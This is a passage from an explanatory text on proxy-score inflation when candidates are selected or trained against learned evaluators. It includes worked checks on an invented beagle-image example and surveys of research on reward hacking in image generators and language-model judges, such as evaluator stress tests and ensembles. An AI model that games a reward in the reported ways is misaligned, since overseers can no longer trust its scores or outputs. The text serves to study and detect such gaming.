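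On ImageNet with ten images per class, this reached 45.3 per cent. Choosing a random region gave 42.6 per cent, so the attention score added about 3 points over chance. Choosing the region with the least attention still gave 41.6 per cent, nearly as good as RDED's published 42.0 per cent. The paper's figures for RDED and for random crops were probably copied from Sun and colleagues' paper, since they are identical. A 3-point lead over copied figures could easily come from a difference in training.

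With a MobileNet-V2 student, replacing one of four selected regions with a small whole photograph raised accuracy from 32.6 to 34.6 per cent. Replacing all four gave 31.8 per cent. A mixture may work best because the whole photograph restores some of the background and variety that selection removes.

Li and colleagues, whose work first appeared in January 2026, try to stop RDED from cutting off parts of large objects. A segmentation model estimates how much of each photograph the object fills. In each class, the program crops the 30 per cent of photographs with the smallest objects and squashes the rest to patch size without cropping them. It then ranks all the patches with RDED's score, so it still favours patches that are easy for the observer to classify.

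On ImageWoof with ten images per class, this raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 46.0 to 47.7 per cent. Results varied by 1 to 1.5 points between runs, so that single gain is uncertain, but the new method also did better in most other settings. Assigning photographs to the two treatments at random gave 45.4 per cent, which suggests that object size is useful information.

Li and colleagues also found that joining patches does not always help. On ImageWoof, four patches per image gave 47.7 per cent and a single patch gave 42.7, but on ImageNette a single patch was better, at 66.6 per cent compared with 63.5. Training a student for a minute or two on each version revealed this difference. The observer's scores could not have revealed it, because RDED computes them for single crops before joining the crops together.

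## Checking a proxy estimate and making it more reliable

Most people who use proxy estimates have no test as quick as training a student model on a small dataset, so they need other ways to check a winning score.

### Why scoring the winner again does not help

A second run of a frozen evaluator on the same input returns the same inflated score, because the evaluator repeats its error. The exact agreement may look reassuring, but it provides no new information. Repeating a measurement normally helps correct for a lucky result because the luck is likely to change. For example, a runner who won a heat with a following wind will probably have less help in the next one.

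This trap has less obvious forms. Converting the logit into a probability or into nats only restates it. Averaging the scores of copies of the picture shifted by a few pixels is slightly better, because it removes part of the error that depends on how the picture lines up with the evaluator's grid. It doesn't remove errors that remain when the picture is shifted, such as mistaking a show lead for evidence of a beagle.

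A fair second estimate therefore needs a real measurement or a different evaluator that was not used in the selection. If a researcher keeps only the grids that two classifiers both rate highly, the search selects for the errors of both, and neither score is a fair check.

### How different the second evaluator must be

With normal values and errors of equal spread, the best of 1,000 candidates scores 4.6 on average, and half of that is inflation. If a second evaluator's errors have the same spread and a correlation of $r$ with the first evaluator's, it gives the winner an average score of

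$$2.3 + 2.3\,r$$

With no correlation this is 2.3, which is the true value. It rises to 3.4 with a correlation of 0.5 and to 4.4 with a correlation of 0.9, so at 0.9 the second evaluator would seem to confirm a score that is twice the true value.

Models from different companies can make very similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports how often pairs of language models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On one set of tests, a Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87 per cent of the time, although neither company has announced a link between them. If each question had four options, two models that erred independently would agree about a third of the time when both were wrong. Agreement was higher between models with the same architecture and between more accurate models. A more accurate second evaluator may therefore share more of the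 first one's errors.

Image evaluators have the same problem. ImageReward and HPS (Human Preference Score) both predict which generated pictures people will prefer. They build on different image-text models, BLIP and CLIP, but their training pictures came from prompts in the same public collection. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used each of them to guide an image generator. With either one, guidance turned more than 80 per cent of the pictures that had shown Black people into pictures that a classifier labelled White. Checking HPS against ImageReward would have missed this bias.

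A similar evaluator can still expose some errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that optimising a language model against one reward model did not improve its score on another trained on the same data. Disagreement from a similar evaluator is therefore a useful warning, but its agreement is weaker evidence.

### Five checks on one grid

Suppose the researcher with the beagles has a pool of 100 crops and a program that picks four different ones to maximise the "beagle" logit. The resulting grid has a logit of 15.3. The researcher wants to know what share of people would pick "beagle" from a list of breeds, and already has the logits and people's answers for a set of ordinary photographs. For photographs with logits near 15.3, 95 per cent of people name the breed correctly, so the proxy estimate for the grid is 95 per cent. The numbers in this example are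 invented.

**Random assemblies.** The researcher draws 1,000 random grids from the same pool and scores them the same way. Their logits average 9.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The winner is 4.2 standard deviations above that average, about as high as the best of 50,000 random grids would be. This shows how hard the program has searched, even if it ran the classifier only a few hundred times, but not how much of the winner's lead is error.

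The researcher can also run the program on 100 crops that contain no dogs. No grid made from these crops has any true value as a beagle, so any gain from the search is error. Suppose random grids from this pool have an average logit of −2.0 and the best grid the search finds has a logit of 2.2. The search can then raise the logit by about four points without a dog in the picture, although its errors on beagle crops may be larger or smaller.

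**Shuffled patches.** The four crops have 23 other arrangements, with an average logit of 14.8. Arrangement accounts for only 0.5 of the winner's logit, and the rest comes from the choice of crops. Shuffling can't reveal a misleading crop because every crop stays in the grid, but replacing the crops one at a time can help find one. In this grid, one crop contains a show lead against grass and hardly any dog, and replacing it with a random beagle crop lowers the logit by 1.9.

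**Score against amount of search.** The researcher repeats the search with smaller pools. The winning logit averages 11.7 with 10 crops and 13.4 with 25, compared with 15.3 for all 100. Normally distributed contributions from the crops would produce a smooth rise like this, while a sudden jump would suggest a rare, very large error. But the best score can't fall as the pool grows, so this curve can't show when the true value stops rising.

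If a program instead scores a fixed list of $N$ candidates, the researcher can calculate the whole curve without running it again. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest as $s_1, \dots, s_N$, the expected best score in a random subset of $n$ candidates is

$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, s_i$$

The fraction is the probability that candidate $i$ is the highest scorer in the subset. To see how another measurement changes with more search, we can keep these probabilities and replace each $s_i$ with that measurement of candidate $i$.

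**A second evaluator.** The researcher takes a second classifier with a different architecture and different training photographs. They use ordinary photographs to put its logits on the same scale as the original classifier's. The new classifier also gives random grids an average of 9.0, but gives the winners from pools of 10, 25 and 100 crops only 10.5, 11.5 and 12.1. Its score rises by 0.6 between 25 and 100 crops, compared with 1.9 for the original classifier. A logit of 12.1 corresponds to 81 per cent of people.

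The new classifier's score also rises slightly when another beagle crop replaces the show lead, so probably only the original classifier wrongly treated the lead as evidence. The two classifiers may still share other errors, such as treating seams as evidence.

Finally, the researcher asks 40 people to name the breed in a mix of pictures that includes the winner, random beagle grids, ordinary photographs and grids of other breeds. Nobody sees the same crop twice, because recognising it in one picture would help with the next. The researcher has to include the winner deliberately, because a random sample of 30 from the 1,000 grids would have only a 3 per cent chance of containing it.

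Of the 40 people, 28 (70 per cent) name the beagle in the winning grid. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 55 to 82 per cent, so even its upper end is well below the estimate of 95 per cent. Photographs that 70 per cent of people recognise have logits near 10.3, which puts the inflation at 5.0.

The random grids have an average logit of 9.0, which predicts that 60 per cent of answers will be correct. Only 52 per cent are, which corresponds to a logit of 8.0, so the classifier overrates grids by about 1.0 before any selection. If this also applies to the winner, selection caused the remaining 4.0. People still recognise the winner more often than a random grid, so the program made a good choice.

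People's answers are the decisive check here because they are what the proxy is meant to estimate. If the researcher wanted training data instead, the equivalent test would be to train one student model on the grids and another on random photographs with equally good labels, then compare the two.

### Image generators trained on learned scores

Real image generators show the same pattern, with one score rising steadily while others hardly move. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained a generator called Janus-Pro to maximise a learned score. Reward hacking is the usual name for gaining reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. They ran four versions of the training:

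- with HPS;
- with GDino, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present;
- with ORM, a vision-language model that judges whether the picture matches the prompt;
- with HPS and GDino together.

Training generally raised the chosen score and similar scores. Training on HPS raised HPS and a separate aesthetic score, but made the model worse at showing the right objects in the right places. Training on GDino or ORM did the reverse. Three broader scores did not rise consistently under any of the four rewards. After about 1,200 steps of training on HPS, the scores began to collapse.

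Some faults in the pictures depended on the reward. HPS led to garish, oversaturated colours, while GDino and ORM led to simple scenes with the object in the middle. All four versions also produced structural artifacts such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

Hong and colleagues tested whether the evaluators could detect such faults. They made 202 pairs of pictures, one clean and one with artifacts, and recorded which got the higher score. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs, little better than chance, and the aesthetic score did so in only 84. ImageReward was the best of the eight existing evaluators, with 133. GDino gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, which makes sense because an object detector can still recognize a bent racket as a racket. When an evaluator gives clean and damaged pictures equal scores, training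 on those scores does not discourage the damage.

But some of the gain in score was real. Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate the pictures on a separate set of prompts. The table shows its average ratings out of 100 for the versions of Janus-Pro with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Generator | Match to the prompt | Realism | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, before training | 24.2 | 35.5 | 37.9 |
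| 1 billion, trained on HPS | 29.6 | 45.2 | 61.2 |
| 7 billion, before training | 43.4 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| 7 billion, trained on HPS | 41.6 | 47.5 | 65.3 |
| 7 billion, trained on HPS and GDino | 47.8 | 57.0 | 67.6 |

The smaller generator improved on all three ratings when trained on HPS alone. The larger one produced more attractive but less realistic images, perhaps because it had less room for easy improvement, and adding GDino improved it on all three ratings. However, GPT-4o is itself a learned evaluator and may, like HPS, score bright colours highly.

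### The Evaluator Stress Test

A stress test looks for inflation by changing an input in a way that should not affect its true value. If the score falls a lot, the evaluator was probably rewarding something irrelevant. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, turned this idea into the Evaluator Stress Test. For a written answer, the test makes five versions with a different format, for example with paragraphs turned into bullet points, and five with altered content in the same format. It then calculates

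$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{format}}}{\Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{content}}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average fall in score after that kind of change. A value above about 0.6 counts as a sign that the answer is exploiting the evaluator. In one of the paper's examples, a good answer lost 0.08 from the format changes and 0.15 from the content changes, which gives 0.35. A padded answer lost 0.31 from the format changes but gained 0.12 from the content changes, which gives about 1.6. The paper states that $G$ lies between 0 and 1, but this is only true if neither kind of change raises the score.

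The best-known figures for the test come from reinforcement learning in games and simulated control tasks. On 2,156 episodes that experts had labelled, Akter and colleagues report a precision of 78.4 per cent (the share of alarms that are correct) and a recall of 81.7 per cent (the share of real cases that set off an alarm). The experts found reward hacking in 21.3 per cent of the episodes, or about 460, so the system would catch about 375 of these, miss about 85 and raise about 100 false alarms.

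These figures are not good evidence for the stress test, because they come from a combination of six detectors, none of which, as the paper describes them, alters an input and scores it again. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) had already reported the same precision and recall for the same detectors in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, an earlier version of the work that did not include the stress test. Two of the detectors also compare the reward with the true objective, so they need a measurement of the target quantity, which someone with a proxy estimate usually lacks.

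The results for language models are more relevant. On 1,200 labelled examples, Akter and colleagues report 74.2 per cent precision and 78.6 per cent recall for a system that combines the stress test with two other detectors. They present these as overall figures, but they are identical to the results for the best of eight combinations of task and judge, and the other seven are all lower. Another table lists 71.7 per cent precision and 75.2 per cent recall for the full system, which is more plausible.

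Used alone, the stress test caught 76 per cent of the answers that exploited format, but only 12 to 18 per cent of those with confident false statements, flattery or invented citations. Those faults survive a change of format. A detector that tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings caught 67 to 71 per cent of the answers with those faults, but it needs people to supply the ratings.

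A stress test for the beagle grid could change the format by blending the seams and the content by replacing a crop. It would detect a score that depended on the seams. It would probably miss one that depended on the show lead, because replacing the crop with the lead counts as a change of content, so the fall in score would look legitimate.

### Searching less

The simplest remedy is to try fewer candidates. In the example, using 25 crops instead of 100 would lower the winning logit from 15.3 to 13.4 and probably reduce the inflation. But the new classifier also gave the winner from the larger pool a higher score, 12.1 against 11.5, so the smaller search would probably lose some real quality. Limiting the search improves the result only if the true value has started to fall, and detecting that requires an outside measurement.

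People who train image generators often stop training early for this reason. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that early stopping can halt training before the pictures collapse but doesn't remove the cause. The evaluator still has errors, and a longer or better search will find them.

The researcher could instead keep the full search and correct the estimate. The winner's logit was 6.3 above the average for random grids, but people's answers supported a gain of only 2.3, about 37 per cent of that. If another search with the same program and a similar pool produced a logit of 14.0, the corrected value would be 8.0 + 0.37 × 5.0, or about 9.8. One grid and 40 people are not enough for a reliable correction, but twenty measured winners might be enough for a useful one.

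### Averaging several evaluators

Averaging the scores of several evaluators reduces the errors they do not share. If each of $J$ evaluators has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and every pair of errors has a correlation of $r$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,r\right)$$

This equals the variance of an average over $J/(1 + (J-1)\,r)$ independent evaluators. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) estimated that four language-model evaluators were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The formula then gives a correlation of about 0.56, so averaging the four reduces the typical error by only 18 per cent compared with using one. Even an unlimited number of evaluators with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones.

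Comparing the evaluators' scores can't reveal their shared error either, because disagreement shows only the part of the error that averaging already reduces. If four evaluators all give a grid a score of 8, the true value could be 8 with no errors, or 5 with a shared error of 3. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general.

Estimating the error that a group of models shares requires a measure from outside the group. If that measure is another model, its random error can't be told apart from the shared error. Two outside measures with independent errors can solve this, but good ones are hard to find. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, the scores of two such models correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

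They also tested whether averaging helps choose better answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each mathematics problem, and they used different combinations of five evaluators to pick the best. Averaging all five found a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than a single evaluator did on average, with a confidence interval of 0.3 to 5.8 points. It also reduced the inflation of the winning score. More elaborate rules, such as taking the lowest of the five scores, did not clearly choose better answers than the plain average. The small model was right only 3 per cent of the time, so the size of the benefit may differ where good answers are more common.

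Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining reward models worked better when the models were pretrained from different random seeds than when only their fine-tuning seeds differed. Both kinds of group were better than a single reward model, but there were some faults that every member missed. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging helps if the evaluators are unbiased, and attributes the limits of averaging in practice to the common habit of training all the evaluators from the same base model.

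Training a model against the average is a harder test than choosing from a list. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of evaluators gave a smoother training signal than a single evaluator did, and accuracy on mathematics problems rose at first. With longer training, the group's score kept rising while accuracy fell, as had happened with a single evaluator.

### Penalising unfamiliar inputs

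Another remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score for inputs that are far from the evaluator's training data:

$$S(x) - \lambda\, d(x)$$

Here $d(x)$ is a distance measure and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty works only if the distance is larger for inputs that the evaluator overrates. Every four-crop grid has the same two seams, so a penalty that depended mostly on seams would lower all the scores about equally and would not change which grid scores highest.

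*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) builds the penalty into the evaluator's training. The method uses gradient ascent to find inputs that the evaluator rates highly, then trains it to give them lower scores. Doing only this would also lower the scores of familiar inputs, so the training raises those at the same time. It minimises

$$\text{prediction error} + \alpha\left(\bar S_{\text{found}} - \bar S_{\text{data}}\right)$$

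where $\bar S_{\text{found}}$ is the average score of the inputs that the search found, $\bar S_{\text{data}}$ is the average for the training data, and $\alpha$ controls how cautious the evaluator becomes. Under several assumptions, the evaluator's score is then a lower bound on the true value of the inputs that the search encounters.

With a lower bound, the researcher with the beagles could report that at least a certain share of people would recognise the breed. But the method needs training data with known true values, which few people have for grids. It also protects only against the kind of search used in training. An evaluator trained not to overrate images made by gradient ascent on pixels may still overrate a grid of real crops, so the training would have to use the same assembly program as the final search.

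### Training on assembled inputs

Training an evaluator on grids makes seams in a picture less likely to cause errors, but choosing the best-scoring grid still inflates the score.

The labels matter as much as the pictures. If every grid of beagle crops is labelled "beagle", the classifier learns to recognise beagles in grids, including grids that people find confusing. To predict how many people would name the breed, it must be trained on grids labelled with people's answers. Even a few hundred might be enough to fit a correction to the existing score.

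Hong and colleagues took a similar approach with their image generators. They labelled about 200 generated pictures as clean or damaged, then used these examples to refine the question that a vision-language model answers about each picture. The resulting evaluator, ArtifactReward, scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 test pairs. When they added it to the rewards during training, GPT-4o's rating for realism rose in all ten combinations of generator and reward. For the larger generator trained on HPS, it rose from 47.5 to 66.1. Attractiveness often fell a little, probably because the colours became less vivid.

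ArtifactReward targets faults that people had already noticed. It is also frozen, so a longer search could find damaged pictures that it scores as clean. Earlier attempts to retrain classifiers on pictures that had fooled them gave mixed results for much the same reason.

### Restricting the search to natural-looking images

Many high-scoring pictures look like noise, so one remedy is to search only among pictures that look natural. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, showed that a search against CLIP can produce recognisable pictures without a separate image generator. CLIP reduces the 150,528 colour values in an image to 512 numbers, so a vast number of different pictures produce nearly the same 512 numbers. Some of these pictures look natural, but an ordinary gradient search usually ends at one that looks like noise.

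Their method changes how the search describes a picture. Instead of adjusting each pixel separately, it adds up layers of different resolution:

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_{r} \text{resize}(P_r)\Big)$$

The layer $P_1$ is a single colour for the whole picture, $P_2$ is a two by two grid of colours, and so on up to 224 by 224. The program enlarges every layer to full size before adding them, and the tanh function keeps the result within the range of valid colours. Gradient ascent then adjusts all the layers together to raise the CLIP score. Changing one number in a coarse layer changes thousands of pixels, which probably makes broad shapes develop faster than fine noise.

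At each of 100 steps, the program also scores 32 copies of the picture with random shifts and added noise, so a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions adds little to the score. It averages the gradients from three CLIP models, although Fort and Whitaker found that one was enough.

The results include volcanoes, winter streets and national flags, most of them easy to recognise. Fort and Whitaker argue that adversarial examples may be a symptom of optimisation that ignores the structure of natural images, rather than a basic limit of the models. One comparison supports this. Searching over pixels directly gave noise, adding shifts and several models gave some structure, and adding the layers gave a coherent picture. However, the evidence is a set of example pictures with no human ratings or count of failures, and Fort and Whitaker acknowledge that they cannot fully explain why the layers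 work. The method also steers the search away from noisy pictures without correcting the evaluator, which still gives them high scores.

The method did not remove every error in the score either. The generated images tended to spell out the subject in written words, so Fort and Whitaker subtracted part of the score for the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". They did the same for "multiple exposure" to stop the search from stacking several images in one picture. Text and repeated content can both look natural, so a preference for natural structure does not exclude them, and someone had to notice each problem and write a correction for it.

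Fort and Whitaker did not test whether their pictures scored higher than they should have, and other work shows that realistic pictures often do. In an example from *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), the prompt was for a conical chef's hat behind a round snowball. A generator trained on HPSv3, a newer version of HPS, added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and the picture still got a high score. Unedited photographs and pictures with natural pieces pasted in, such as the bee with the traffic light, can also get high scores for the wrong class.

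The bias in HPS and ImageReward is harder to see than a high score for coloured noise, which is obviously wrong. Abdel Magid and colleagues kept the generator's weights fixed and adjusted only its random starting noise, so the results were still pictures that the generator could normally produce. Their test prompts described scenes such as a doctor working at a hospital, without mentioning race or sex. Changing the person's apparent race does not make such a picture better, so any increase in score from that change is error. They found the bias by comparing many pictures before and after the search. A person who saw only the final picture of a doctor would have no reason to doubt its score.
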